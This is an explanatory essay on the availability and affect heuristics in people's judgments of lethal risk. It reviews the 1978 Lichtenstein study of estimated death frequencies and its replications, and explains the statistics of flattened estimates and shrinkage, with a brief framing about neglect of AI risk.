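# The availability and affect heuristics in judgments of lethal risk, and their use to explain neglect of AI risk

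## What the two heuristics claim

The availability heuristic and the affect heuristic are mental shortcuts that psychologists have proposed to explain how people judge danger. People using the availability heuristic judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, while those using the affect heuristic go by whether it feels good or bad to them. Since the 1970s psychologists have used these ideas to explain why the public misjudges familiar risks such as diseases and accidents, and in the 2000s some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) extended them to dangers that have no precedent.

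That extension raises the question of whether people neglect unprecedented risks because no example comes to mind. An unprecedented risk is a possible disaster that has never happened, such as human extinction. Anyone who answers yes claims both that people neglect such risks and that the lack of examples is the cause. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, since people might also ignore a danger because nobody has told them about it, or because they have considered it and think it improbable.

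### Heuristics and biases

A heuristic, in this literature, is a rule of thumb that replaces a hard judgment with an easier one. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974), compares this to judging distance by eye. Nearby objects usually look sharper than distant ones, so people use sharpness to judge distance. In poor visibility, objects look less sharp, and people overestimate how far away they are. A bias is an error like this one, in a predictable direction.

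Tversky and Kahneman considered heuristics quite useful in general. They denied that the errors came from wishful thinking or carelessness, since several of the worst ones persisted even when they paid people for accuracy. A heuristic is a mental process, but researchers see only the bias, a pattern in people's answers that more than one process can produce.

### Availability

*Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) defines the availability heuristic as estimating frequency or probability "by the ease with which instances or associations could be brought to mind". The shortcut usually works because people recall members of large classes faster and better than members of small ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes recall easy. For example, seeing a house on fire probably raises a person's estimate of the chance of house fires more than reading about one in the local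 paper does.

One passage of the 1973 article describes availability as ease of retrieval, a sense of how easily examples would come to mind. A person can have this sense without retrieving any examples, much as one can tell that a puzzle is hard before solving it. But Tversky and Kahneman measured availability by the amount recalled, the number of examples a person actually brings to mind. They gave 28 people categories such as flowers or Russian novelists. For each category, half of the participants had seven seconds to guess how many members they could name in two minutes, and the other half had two minutes to name them. Over 16 categories, the average guesses and the average counts correlated at 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. The example in the 1974 article also suggests counting, since it says that one may assess the risk of heart attack in middle age by recalling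 cases among one's acquaintances.

Ease and amount of recall normally rise together, which is why the definition could cover both for so long, but they can conflict. Suppose a man immediately thinks of three acquaintances who had heart attacks and, after ten minutes of effort, has thought of nine. The additional examples should raise his estimate of the risk if he goes by the amount recalled, but the struggle to find the last few should lower it if he goes by ease.

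Tversky and Kahneman proposed that when an event has no past instances to count or recall, people construct scenarios that lead from the present situation to the event. They judge the event's likelihood by how plausible the scenarios are or how hard they were to produce. If no reasonable scenario comes to mind, the event seems impossible or very unlikely, but a single compelling one can make it seem probable.

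This part of the theory predicts errors in both directions. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1974 that people may grossly underestimate the risk of an undertaking if some of its dangers never occur to them. But they had earlier suggested that a film in which an accident starts a thermonuclear war can raise viewers' estimates of the chance of such a war, even though none has happened. On their account, then, lack of precedent leads people to neglect a risk only when neither imagination nor fiction has supplied examples of it.

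Tversky and Kahneman did not test their remarks on unique events, which they described as partly speculation. All the experiments in their 1973 article used questions with countable answers, such as whether more English words have K as their first or their third letter. The closest thing to evidence was a 1962 monograph on flood plains by the geographer Robert Kates, who thought that recent floods set an upper limit on the losses that managers there considered worth their concern. Those managers had seen smaller floods, and people who underrate a flood larger than any they remember may not also underrate a kind of disaster that nobody has ever seen.

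### Affect

The affect heuristic is judging the risks and benefits of something by one's overall good or bad feeling about it. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people's mental images of things carry positive and negative tags, and that people consult this pool of tags because doing so is quicker than weighing pros and cons.

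*Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2003) describes affect as a "faint whisper of emotion", distinct from outright fear. The paper also suggests that affect may explain some of what psychologists had attributed to availability, since the images people remember come with feelings attached. A murder is both easier to remember and more disturbing than a death from diabetes, so both heuristics predict that people will overestimate the risk of murder. According to *How Do People Judge Risks* (Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, 2012), nobody had yet systematically tested the two accounts against each other.

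### Four judgments that go by the name of risk

When people say that a risk is large, they may mean any of several things, which researchers measure with different questions. The table lists four of these questions, with the answers an imaginary woman might give about nuclear power.

| Judgment | Question | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judged frequency | How many people die of it in a year? | Hardly any, in an ordinary year |
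| Probability of one's own death from it | How likely is it to kill you? | Next to nil: the nearest reactor is 500 miles away |
| Perceived riskiness | How risky is it, on a scale? | Near the top: one accident could kill thousands |
| Worry | How much does it trouble you? | Not much: she seldom thinks about it |

Her answers are consistent with each other. She rates the technology as very risky because of what could happen in a bad year, and she lives too far away to be among the victims.

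In Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *Rating the Risks* (1979), experts' ratings of riskiness closely followed annual deaths, while lay people's ratings were only moderately related to them. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous. A person can therefore rate something as very risky while expecting few deaths from it in an ordinary year, so a researcher cannot infer the expected toll from the rating alone.

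Careful studies separate judgments of how common a cause of death is from other judgments about risk. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people which of two causes of death was more likely. They wanted judgments about the United States as a whole, so they added to the instructions, "We do not mean more likely for you". Pachur and colleagues separately measured judged frequency, perceived risk and the value of a statistical life (roughly, how much money it is worth spending to prevent one death).

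Tversky and Kahneman defined the availability heuristic as a way of judging frequency and probability. Finucane and colleagues based their case for the affect heuristic on ratings of risk and benefit. Neither definition covers worry, or what people do about a danger after judging it. An argument that uses people's mistaken estimates of death counts to explain public indifference to AI therefore needs a further premise linking those estimates to how concerned people are.

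### Four statistical tools

Lichtenstein and colleagues compiled annual death rates for many causes. Per 100 million US residents, the rates include 44 deaths from tornadoes, 9,200 from homicide and 360,000 from heart disease. On a linear scale 36 centimetres long, with heart disease at the far end, homicide would be 9 millimetres from zero and tornadoes less than a twentieth of a millimetre. A logarithmic scale separates them by giving equal distances to equal ratios. If the scale starts at 1 and each centimetre is a factor of ten, tornadoes are at 1.6 centimetres, homicide at 4.0 and heart disease at 5.6. Errors are also measured as ratios, so a guess of 100 for a true rate of 10 is as far off as a guess of 100,000 for a true rate of 10,000.

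The geometric mean is the average that suits such a scale. For three numbers, it is the cube root of their product; for two numbers, it is the square root. If three people guess 10, 100 and 10,000 deaths, the ordinary mean is 3,370, which depends almost entirely on the highest guess, while the geometric mean is about 215. The geometric mean also treats opposite errors alike. Suppose one person thinks fireworks kill five times as many people as measles, and another thinks measles kills five times as many as fireworks. As ratios of fireworks to measles, these answers are 5 and 0.2. Their geometric mean is 1, a tie, whereas their ordinary mean of 2.6 would wrongly favour fireworks. Lichtenstein and colleagues used the geometric mean to average people's answers, entering the inverse of the ratio for anyone who had picked the wrong cause.

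A regression line is the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from a set of points to the line. A point's residual is its vertical distance from the line. Suppose people's estimates for four invented causes of death, averaged by the geometric mean, are as follows, with the line fitted on logarithmic scales.

| Cause | Actual deaths | Average estimate | Value on the line | Estimate divided by line value |
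|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 100 | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |
| C | 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| D | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2 |

Each time the actual deaths rise a hundredfold, the line rises only tenfold, so people in this example underestimate the differences between causes. The last column gives the residuals, which on a logarithmic scale amount to ratios. People's estimate for cause D is fifty times too low, yet its residual is positive because the estimate is twice what the line predicts. A researcher who writes that people "overestimate" a cause may be comparing their estimate with the true number or with the line, so it helps to check which. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that their fitted line, which was slightly curved, was too flat and that particular causes departed from it, and they treated these as two separate biases.

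A Bayes factor measures how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. In a problem from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article, an urn holds balls of two colours, two thirds of one and one third of the other, and the question is whether most are red or white. Each red ball drawn is twice as probable if most are red (2/3 against 1/3), so it multiplies the factor by 2, and each white ball halves it. Drawing four red balls and one white gives a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 8 in favour of a red majority, while drawing twelve red and eight white gives 16. Most people wrongly feel that the draw of five is stronger evidence, because a higher share of it is red.

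With eight red balls and twelve white, the factor is 1/16, and values below 1 favour the other hypothesis. A value near 1 means the data barely favour one hypothesis over the other, which is different from evidence against either. The factor also does not account for how probable the hypotheses were beforehand. Someone who had thought a white majority 100 times more likely than a red one would still think it about 6 times more likely after a factor of 16 for red.

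### Repeating a finding and confirming its explanation

The inverse relation is the finding that people judge things they consider riskier to be less beneficial, and the reverse. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a replication of an experiment by Finucane and colleagues, reports two well-powered studies that again found a strong negative relation between judged risk and judged benefit. Its abstract describes the original finding as "consistent with" an explanation from affect. That caution is justified, because repeating a result doesn't necessarily show why it occurs. Finucane and colleagues had themselves conceded that people in an earlier study, published by Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic in 1994, might have worked out a net balance of risk and benefit and reported it on both scales, which would not require feelings. They designed their own experiments to separate the two accounts. A larger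 sample will not settle whether they succeeded, because that depends on the logic of the design.

Replications can establish the inverse relation beyond serious doubt without helping to choose between its explanations. Suppose the affect account and the net-balance account both give the relation a probability of 0.9 of appearing in any new study. Each successful replication then has a Bayes factor of 1 between the two accounts, and so do ten successful replications combined. Suppose also that, if there were no real relation, a study would still find one by chance with probability 0.1. Each success then has a Bayes factor of 9 against that hypothesis, and two independent successes have a combined factor of 81.

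Research on causes of death has the same difficulty. Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed their participants' errors to availability, and later writers mostly took this explanation for granted. According to Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, neither the original team nor its successors had tested specific predictions from the heuristic; they had used it only to explain results afterwards. When Hertwig and colleagues compared four possible mechanisms, two performed best, and almost equally well. In one, people count the deaths they can recall among family, friends and acquaintances. In the other, they keep a roughly accurate record of how often things happen, but unreliable processing draws their estimates toward the average. These are very different mental processes, but participants' answers could hardly distinguish them.

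To test whether availability explains neglect of a risk, a researcher has to vary how easily examples come to mind, hold other information constant, and see whether people's estimates of the risk change. For an unprecedented risk, the examples would have to be scenarios. One group might read facts about a disaster's likelihood, while another reads the same facts and a detailed story of how it happens. If the story made no difference to the estimates, lack of examples would be a poor explanation of neglect, even if neglect were widespread.

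## The 1978 study of judged death frequencies

Lichtenstein and colleagues did not vary how easily people could recall deaths. They compared people's estimates with official statistics.

Psychologists at the time had some reason to expect people to judge the frequency of different causes of death accurately. In laboratory experiments, people who had watched a series of lights, letters or numbers could usually report quite well how often each one had appeared. But people learn about deaths over a lifetime, mostly at second hand and often with strong feelings. The few studies of real hazards were small. For a 1972 dissertation, Selvidge asked five people to rank accidents and crimes by frequency and then to estimate the numbers. Their rankings were fairly good but their estimates were poor, and Selvidge called for a much larger study.

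### Choosing the deadlier of two causes

For Experiment 1, Lichtenstein and colleagues chose 41 causes of death from US statistics for 1968 to 1973, leaving out obscure causes and those whose death counts varied widely from year to year. The list ranged from smallpox, which had killed nobody in the country since 1949, to "all disease", at 849,000 deaths per 100 million residents. They arranged these causes into 106 pairs. In some pairs, such as fireworks and measles, one cause killed only about 1.2 times as many people as the other. In the pair of stroke and botulism, stroke killed about 100,000 times as many.

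Two groups judged every pair. The first was 111 students who had answered an advertisement in the University of Oregon's campus newspaper. The second was 77 women from the local League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, whom the researchers regarded as among the best-informed citizens in town. Each person marked the cause more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, then wrote down how many times more likely it was. The answer sheet included a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000,000 as a guide.

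On average, the students chose correctly in 71.3 percent of pairs and the League members in 76.8 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Both groups were generally right when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, and often wrong when the difference was smaller. In the ten pairs with the largest differences, where one cause killed over 8,000 times as many people as the other, between 86 and 99 percent of the students were right. About 30 years later, Hertwig and colleagues gave the same 106 pairs to 45 students in Berlin, who scored 71.2 percent.

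The table lists some of the larger errors. The deadlier cause comes first in each pair, and the judged ratios are geometric means. A judged ratio below 1 means that the group, on average, thought the second cause was deadlier.

| Pair | True ratio | Students correct | Students' judged ratio | League correct | League's judged ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke, all accidents | 1.85 | 20% | 0.04 | 23% | 0.13 |
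| Appendicitis, pregnancy (with childbirth and abortion) | 2.0 | 17% | 0.10 | 10% | 0.07 |
| Asthma, tornado | 20.9 | 42% | 0.36 | 68% | 3.53 |
| Lightning, botulism | 52 | 37% | 0.30 | 45% | 0.32 |
| Motor vehicle accidents, diabetes | 1.42 | 99% | 356 | 96% | 99.6 |
| Stroke, botulism | 102,000 | 96% | 106 | 95% | 468 |

Stroke killed 85 percent more people than all accidents combined, yet the students thought accidents killed about 26 times as many people as stroke. Only the students made the well-known mistake of thinking that tornadoes killed more people than asthma. Most League members knew that asthma killed more, but they put the ratio at 3.5 when it was about 21. People could also pick the right cause but greatly exaggerate the difference. Nearly everyone knew that motor vehicle accidents killed more people than diabetes, but the students put the ratio at 356 when it was about 1.4.

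These answers were too consistent to be random guesses. The students judged accidents 26.3 times as deadly as stroke and stroke 10.5 times as deadly as emphysema. If they had a definite scale in mind, they should have judged accidents about 276 times as deadly as emphysema, and their average answer for that pair was 269. The researchers could make this check on 18 sets of three causes. The direct and multiplied ratios correlated at 0.99 for the students and 0.97 for the League members. The two groups also made much the same mistakes.

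Individuals did much worse than the averages suggest. On a logarithmic scale, the students' average ratios had a correlation of 0.69 with the true ratios, but the median student's had a correlation of only 0.45. The median student was typically wrong by a factor of about 22, and the median League member by a factor of about 18. Being well informed helped the League members choose the deadlier cause, and they did better than the students on 80 of the 106 pairs. But their ratios were closer to the truth on only 62 pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

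### Words and occupations

In Experiment 2, Lichtenstein and colleagues repeated the task with other material to find out whether people misjudge death rates because of something peculiar to deaths or because people are generally bad at writing down large ratios. They asked 111 students to compare 100 pairs of English words, such as "the" and "cork", by how often each appears in print. Another 118 people compared 95 pairs of occupations, such as registered nurse and lay midwife, by how many Americans worked in them.

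People did best with words, less well with occupations and worst with causes of death. The correlation between the logarithms of judged and true ratios was 0.90 for words, 0.81 for occupations and 0.69 for the students' judgments of deaths. The slope of the fitted line was 1.03 for words, 0.84 for occupations and 0.70 for the League members' judgments of deaths, where a slope of 1 would mean that judged ratios rose in proportion to true ones. People began to underestimate ratios above about 50 for deaths and above about 1,000 for occupations. They did not underestimate word ratios at any size, and overstated most of them by a factor of about two.

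The people who judged word frequencies were evidently willing to write large numbers when they thought them correct, so a general reluctance to write large numbers can't explain the flat line for deaths. The researchers suggested that exposure might matter instead. People see far more samples of English text than of other people's jobs, and more samples of jobs than of deaths. The deaths they hear about are also unrepresentative.

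However, the tasks also differed in their opening pairs. Everyone judging deaths started with polio and tornadoes, and gave an average ratio of 4.3 (students) or 18 (League members). The average was 116 for the first pair of words and 265 for the first pair of occupations. Lichtenstein and colleagues pointed out that people may judge later pairs by comparison with their first answer, in which case the small opening ratio could have lowered the later answers about deaths. A better comparison would have started all three tasks with pairs of about the same ratio.

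### Estimating yearly deaths

If someone comparing two causes of death says tornadoes kill more people than asthma, the researcher cannot tell whether the person's figure for tornadoes is too high or the one for asthma too low. In Experiment 3, therefore, 74 students estimated how many Americans died of each cause in a year. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers supplied one true figure, telling 40 students that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. The students saw all the causes on a single sheet, and the researchers encouraged them to go back and change answers until the whole set looked right.

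Before the analysis, the researchers dropped three students whose estimates added up to more than 50 million deaths, when the true total was about 3.6 million, and one student whose estimates were all very low. That left 39 students in the motor vehicle group and 31 in the electrocution group.

The students with the larger standard gave higher average figures for 34 of the 41 causes. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, reported that the two groups' estimates differed by as much as a factor of 5. They also described how the wording of a question can shift estimates much further. People asked how many of every 100,000 influenza patients die gave an average of 393. Others, who were told that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and asked how many die, gave an average of 4,800, or 6 per 100,000.

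The estimates formed a shallow curve when plotted against the actual tolls on logarithmic scales. For each group, the researchers fitted a quadratic equation in the logarithm of the actual toll because it matched the averages better than a straight line. The correlation between the averages and the fitted values was 0.92 for the motor vehicle group and 0.93 for the electrocution group, compared with 0.89 and 0.91 for straight lines.

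The motor vehicle group's curve gives an estimate of about 400 deaths a year for lightning, which killed 107 people a year, and about 12,800 for all accidents, which killed 112,750. A thousandfold difference in deaths thus corresponds to a 32-fold difference in estimates. The curve is even flatter for rare causes, and only doubles between poisoning by vitamins (1 death) and tornadoes (90).

The motor vehicle group's curve crosses the line of perfect accuracy at about 800 deaths a year. Students in that group overestimated every cause below that point and underestimated every cause above it. The electrocution group's curve crosses the line less clearly, at about 250 deaths. Infectious hepatitis, which killed 677 people a year, lies between the two points. The motor vehicle group overestimated it, with an average estimate of 907, and the electrocution group underestimated it, with an average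 of 328. The number of deaths below which people overestimate a cause therefore depends on the standard they are given.

The average estimates again matched the actual tolls more closely than individual students' estimates did. On logarithmic scales, the averages had a correlation of 0.89 or 0.91 with the actual tolls, but the median student's correlation was 0.66 in the motor vehicle group and 0.77 in the electrocution group. Even these figures overstate the students' knowledge, because the actual tolls span a range of over 800,000 to 1, and a student who knew only that botulism and lightning kill fewer people than cancer and accidents would do well by this measure.

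Some students' estimates were also inconsistent. In the motor vehicle group, the geometric means for cancer, heart disease and stroke add up to about 84,000 deaths, but the geometric mean for all disease was about 81,000. The geometric mean of a total is never less than the sum of the geometric means of its parts, so at least one student must have estimated fewer deaths from all disease than from those three combined.

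### The primary and the secondary bias

Lichtenstein and colleagues defined two biases from these data. The primary bias is the general flattening. People underestimated large ratios in the paired comparisons, and in the direct estimates they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. The secondary bias is the error that remains for particular causes after allowing for the flattening. In Experiment 1, people judged pairs with the same true ratio very differently. In Experiment 3, the secondary bias was the distance of each cause from the fitted curve.

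The table gives average estimates for eight causes in Experiment 3. The columns headed "against curve" show the estimate divided by the curve's value for that toll, so 1 means no secondary bias.

| Cause | Actual deaths | Motor vehicle group | Against curve | Electrocution group | Against curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox vaccination | 8 | 38 | 0.17 | 14 | 0.22 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 1.82 | 463 | 2.86 |
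| Pregnancy (with childbirth and abortion) | 451 | 1,932 | 2.98 | 935 | 2.78 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.10 | 3,691 | 1.30 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.34 | 1,019 | 0.22 |
| Motor vehicle accidents | 55,350 | 50,000 (supplied) | 6.34 | 33,884 | 5.76 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 6.77 | 91,285 | 9.32 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.49 | 21,503 | 0.51 |

Changing the standard moved most of the estimates up or down, but it barely changed which causes the students overestimated or underestimated relative to the overall trend. Across 40 causes (leaving out smallpox, since zero has no logarithm), the two groups' residuals had a correlation of 0.91. The secondary bias is therefore a reliable feature of how these students judged, whatever explains it.

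Both groups of students estimated homicide deaths at less than half the true number, although writers who cite the study often say that people overestimate homicide. The estimates were high only in comparison with the students' estimates for other causes that kill about as many people. Both groups overestimated deaths from smallpox vaccination, yet it is one of the most "underestimated" causes when measured against the curve. For motor vehicle accidents, the researchers gave one group a figure slightly below the true number, and that figure was over six times the value on the curve. The students overestimated tornado deaths relative to both the true number and the curve.

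The curve also depends on which causes were on the list. Lichtenstein and colleagues included both specific causes, such as breast cancer, and totals, such as "all cancer" and "all disease". A different list would have changed the curve's shape somewhat, and causes near the curve might have ended up on the other side of it. Diabetes and all accidents lie so far from the curve that a modest change would not have moved them across it.

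### How the researchers explained the errors

Lichtenstein and colleagues first rejected two explanations for the primary bias. One was that people simply avoid large numbers, which the results for words had ruled out. The other was that the flattening came from averaging right and wrong answers together, but it also appeared in pairs that nearly everyone got right, such as stroke and botulism.

Anchoring was a more promising explanation. People might start from a representative number and adjust it too little for each cause, which would pull all their estimates towards that number. The effect of the two standards in Experiment 3 fits this well.

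The other possible explanation was availability. People may estimate a death toll from the number of cases they can recall, and they may recall about as many cases of a rare cause as of a common one. Someone who can think of two tornado deaths and three diabetes deaths would then give similar figures for both, although diabetes killed over 400 times as many people. As evidence that recall might be this uniform, the researchers cited a 1966 experiment by Cohen on memory for lists of words. When people remembered any words from a category, they remembered about the same number, however many words the category contained. Cohen's participants had learned the words in a laboratory, and Lichtenstein and colleagues considered only what would follow if recall of deaths worked the same way.

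Hertwig and colleagues later checked that step by asking 40 people in Germany to write down how many deaths from each cause they could recall in their social circle. The number recalled rose with the actual toll, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This weakens the availability account but doesn't refute it, because a rank correlation reflects only the order of the causes. People could recall more deaths from common causes than from rare ones while the counts still differed much less than the actual tolls, which would flatten the curve. But shrinkage, the pulling of uncertain estimates towards a typical value, would flatten it too.

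The researchers thought the secondary bias might arise because people had received unrepresentative information. Newspapers report some kinds of death far more than others, and in Experiment 4 the researchers found that news coverage and other people's reported experience of each cause helped predict the errors. Young people also see few deaths from diseases of old age. Relative to the curve, the students underestimated stroke, stomach cancer and diabetes, and overestimated motor vehicle accidents and pregnancy. Someone with a perfect memory would make the same mistakes if the deaths they had encountered were unrepresentative.

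Memory itself may also distort the sample, because vivid deaths come to mind more easily than dull ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues noted that the most overestimated causes, relative to the curve, included botulism, tornadoes, floods, homicide, accidents and cancer, all of which they called sensational. Most of the underestimated causes, such as asthma, tuberculosis, diabetes and heart disease, seemed to them "undramatic, quiet killers".

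The introduction to their article says that one might expect this contrast, so they did not draw it entirely after the fact. But they did not define a dramatic death or test the difference statistically, as Pachur (2024) points out in *The perception of dramatic risks*. He found that the contrast holds up in the 1978 data but not in later replications.

Without a definition, it is hard to say what would count against the explanation. Lightning is surely a dramatic way to die, yet both groups estimated its frequency at about a third of the curve's value. Pregnancy is not sensational, yet it was among the most overestimated causes, which the researchers could attribute to the students' age. When neither drama nor personal exposure explains an error, they can still appeal to news coverage. All of these factors may well have contributed, but an explanation with this many parts can fit almost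 any list of errors, so the list is weak evidence for any one part.

The article also gives an explanation for some errors that does not involve memory. Only 26 percent of the students and 56 percent of the League members said correctly that smallpox vaccination killed more Americans than smallpox did. The researchers suggested that people might instead have been judging how likely someone with the condition is to die of it. Smallpox is far deadlier than vaccination to the person who gets it, but many people were vaccinated and nobody in the country had smallpox. The same confusion could make people underestimate deaths from asthma, which is common and seldom fatal.

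### Warning people about their errors

In Experiment 5, Lichtenstein and colleagues tested whether warning new groups of students about relying on what comes easily to mind would improve their judgments. One group of 30 judged 31 of the original pairs, 21 of which people had badly misjudged in Experiment 1. These students first read that people judge the likelihood of a cause of death by how easily they can imagine or remember such a death, and by news coverage, and so overestimate memorable causes. The instructions then asked them not to let these factors bias their answers. A control group of 22 judged the same pairs without the warning.

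The warning had no visible effect. The original students had the highest percentage of correct choices on 9 pairs, the control group on 12 and the warned group on 10. Even where the warned group did better, the improvement was small. Diabetes killed 95 times as many people as syphilis, but the original students put the ratio at 2.4 and the warned students at 9.7. Stroke killed 102,000 times as many people as botulism, and the estimates were 106 and 135.

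In an easier second version, the researchers told 56 students that people had seriously misjudged all 19 pairs in front of them, showed them the earlier average answers and asked them to improve on these. They gave 29 of the students a discussion of the likely sources of error, with worked examples. They suggested, for instance, that people overrate hepatitis because of the attention it gets in connection with drug use. On average, 53.8 percent of these students' answers were closer to the truth than the earlier average, compared with 52.4 percent for students who had not seen the discussion and about 50 percent expected from small random adjustments up or down.

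Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that such "frontal attacks" on a bias don't work and that researchers may have to restructure the task. They mentioned an experiment by Beyth-Marom and Fischhoff that partly reduced the bias by making people work hard at producing examples before they estimated how common something was.

The warnings may have failed because people cannot discount how easily examples come to mind, even when they know about the effect, which would be consistent with the availability heuristic. They may equally have failed because the researchers named the wrong cause. The students may also not have known the facts. Someone who learns that people underestimate deaths from diabetes still does not know whether to double the estimate or multiply it by fifty. With 30 students or fewer in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit.

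Overconfidence may have made the students slower to revise their answers. Slovic and colleagues described a follow-up in which people gave odds that they had picked the deadlier of two causes. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73 percent of the time. About 30 percent of participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 on the false claim that homicide killed more people than suicide.

### Hazards without statistics

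Lichtenstein and colleagues could only study hazards with good records, because they needed a true figure to compare with each estimate. They suspected that the same biases operate, and may even be stronger, when people judge hazards without adequate statistics, such as recombinant DNA research and nuclear waste disposal. The errors they expected there included overestimating rare events and being unduly influenced by drama.

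Slovic and colleagues thought that merely discussing an improbable danger could make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence. Tversky and Kahneman had similarly supposed that a film could make nuclear war seem riskier. Slovic and colleagues gave the example of scientists who raised hypothetical dangers of recombinant DNA and soon regretted it, because the scariest scenarios got the most publicity. The 1978 experiments did not test this idea directly, since every cause of death on the list except smallpox had killed Americans within the previous few years.

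## Why rare causes are overestimated and common ones underestimated

People could show the primary bias even if they remembered deaths accurately. Someone who is unsure how many people die of a disease may shift their estimate towards a typical death toll, and someone who has just read a figure on the questionnaire may stay too close to it. Either habit raises estimates for rare causes and lowers them for common ones.

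### Random error is not enough

Hertwig and colleagues argued that much of the gap between judged and actual death tolls comes from "unsystematic variance", or random error. They cited a 2004 argument by Gigerenzer and Fiedler that the primary bias is regression toward the mean, in which cases that are extreme on one of two imperfectly related measurements tend to be less extreme on the other. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu had made a similar argument about overconfidence in 1994. But random error added to correct knowledge does not flatten the line that relates estimates to actual tolls.

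Suppose three causes kill 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people a year. For each cause, half the people guess ten times too high and half guess ten times too low. The geometric mean of the guesses is then right for all three causes, so the line through the averages is not flattened.

The primary bias appears reversed if a researcher sorts the answers by guess instead of by cause, because high guesses are then too high and low guesses too low. Everyone who guessed 100,000 was judging the cause that kills 10,000, and everyone who guessed 10 was judging the cause that kills 100.

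Random error in people's estimates does not by itself flatten the line relating estimated to actual deaths (both in logarithms). The argument from regression toward the mean seems to work because statisticians often express both quantities in standard deviations. The slope then equals the correlation, which random error always pushes below 1. But random error also spreads the estimates more widely, which cancels the effect of the lower correlation when the researcher converts back to logarithms of deaths.

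Hertwig and colleagues analyzed the estimates of 45 students in Berlin in two ways. When they predicted the estimate from the actual toll, they found the usual primary bias. Their fitted curve gives an average estimate of about 45 for a cause that kills 10 people, and about 3,800 for one that kills 20,000. When they predicted the actual toll from the estimate, the pattern reversed. Causes that students put at 100 deaths killed about 245 people on average, and those they put at 100,000 killed about 56,000.

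The second curve shows that the students' answers contained a good deal of random error. That error cannot account for the first curve, so something else must have compressed their estimates. Pure regression toward the mean would make the two curves mirror images, and Hertwig and colleagues noticed that they were not. They suggested that people might avoid very high numbers or might shrink their estimates for good statistical reasons.

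Random error probably explains many wrong choices about which of two causes of death is more common. Hertwig and colleagues used the spread of the Berlin estimates to predict what proportion of people would pick the rarer cause in each of the 106 pairs. These predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual proportions, and were too high for 82 pairs.

Random error can also flatten the line relating estimated to actual deaths, because nobody can guess fewer than zero. People who misjudge a cause that kills one person a year will therefore mostly err upwards. If half of them guess 10 and the other half write 1 when they would have guessed 0.1, the geometric mean is about 3. This effect is too small to explain why the car-accident group in Experiment 3 estimated 379 deaths a year from botulism, which killed two.

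### Shrinkage toward a typical value

Suppose a woman vaguely remembers that some disease kills 100,000 people a year, and she knows that most causes of death kill far fewer. The figure she remembers is more likely to be too high than too low, because smaller tolls are more common, so her best guess is below 100,000. If she thinks a typical toll is 1,000, and trusts her memory and her general knowledge equally, she should guess 10,000, which is halfway between 1,000 and 100,000 on a logarithmic scale.

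The general rule follows from a short calculation, with every quantity in logarithms. Let t be the true value for a cause, and suppose that true values vary around a typical value m with variance V. A person's evidence is t plus a random error with variance E. The person gives the evidence a weight w and the typical value the remaining weight:

estimate = w × evidence + (1 − w) × typical value

The estimate then misses the truth by w times the random error, minus (1 − w) times the distance between t and m. The average squared miss is w²E + (1 − w)²V, which is smallest when

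w = V / (V + E)

With perfect evidence, E is zero and w is 1, so the person ignores the typical value, m. As the evidence gets worse, w falls towards 0 and all the estimates approach m. If many people follow the rule and their random errors are independent, averaging cancels the errors but not the pull towards m, so the averages lie on a line with slope w.

In ordinary numbers, the average estimate is the typical toll multiplied by (actual toll ÷ typical toll) to the power w. For the car-accident group, a weight w of 0.45 and a typical toll of 800 deaths fit fairly well. The weight is roughly the slope of the group's curve at 1,000 deaths, and the typical toll is roughly where the curve crosses the line of perfect accuracy. For stroke, the actual toll of 209,100 is 261 times the typical toll. Raising 261 to the power 0.45 gives 12.2, so the predicted average estimate is 12.2 × 800, or about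 9,800 deaths.

| Cause | Actual deaths | Shrinkage rule | Students' average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 54 | 379 |
| Whooping cough | 15 | 134 | 171 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 3,300 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 4,600 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 9,800 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 17,300 | 25,900 |

The students underestimated stroke by a factor of 20, and the rule accounts for nearly all of that error. It also correctly predicts whether they overestimated or underestimated each cause in the table. But because the rule's two numbers were chosen to fit the students' answers, a general resemblance is weak evidence that the students were shrinking their estimates.

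A better check uses a figure that was not used to choose the weights. If people give their evidence the ideal weight w, and the true values have variance V, then the variance of one person's estimates is wV, and so is their covariance with the true values. The correlation between the estimates and the true values is therefore the square root of w. For a weight of 0.45 that is 0.67, and the median student in the car-accident group had a correlation of 0.66.

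In the electrocution group the median was 0.77, which implies a weight of 0.59, while the group's curve has a slope of about 0.52 at 1,000 deaths. The match is rougher for this group, but the group whose members were more accurate had the steeper curve. This is an approximate check, since it compares one typical student with an average over many students.

The rule's estimates are too low at both ends of the range, for botulism as well as for heart disease, because a constant weight gives a straight line and the students' averages curve upwards. The students may have known less about rare causes and so given less weight to what they knew about them, which could explain the curve, but nobody measured how much they knew.

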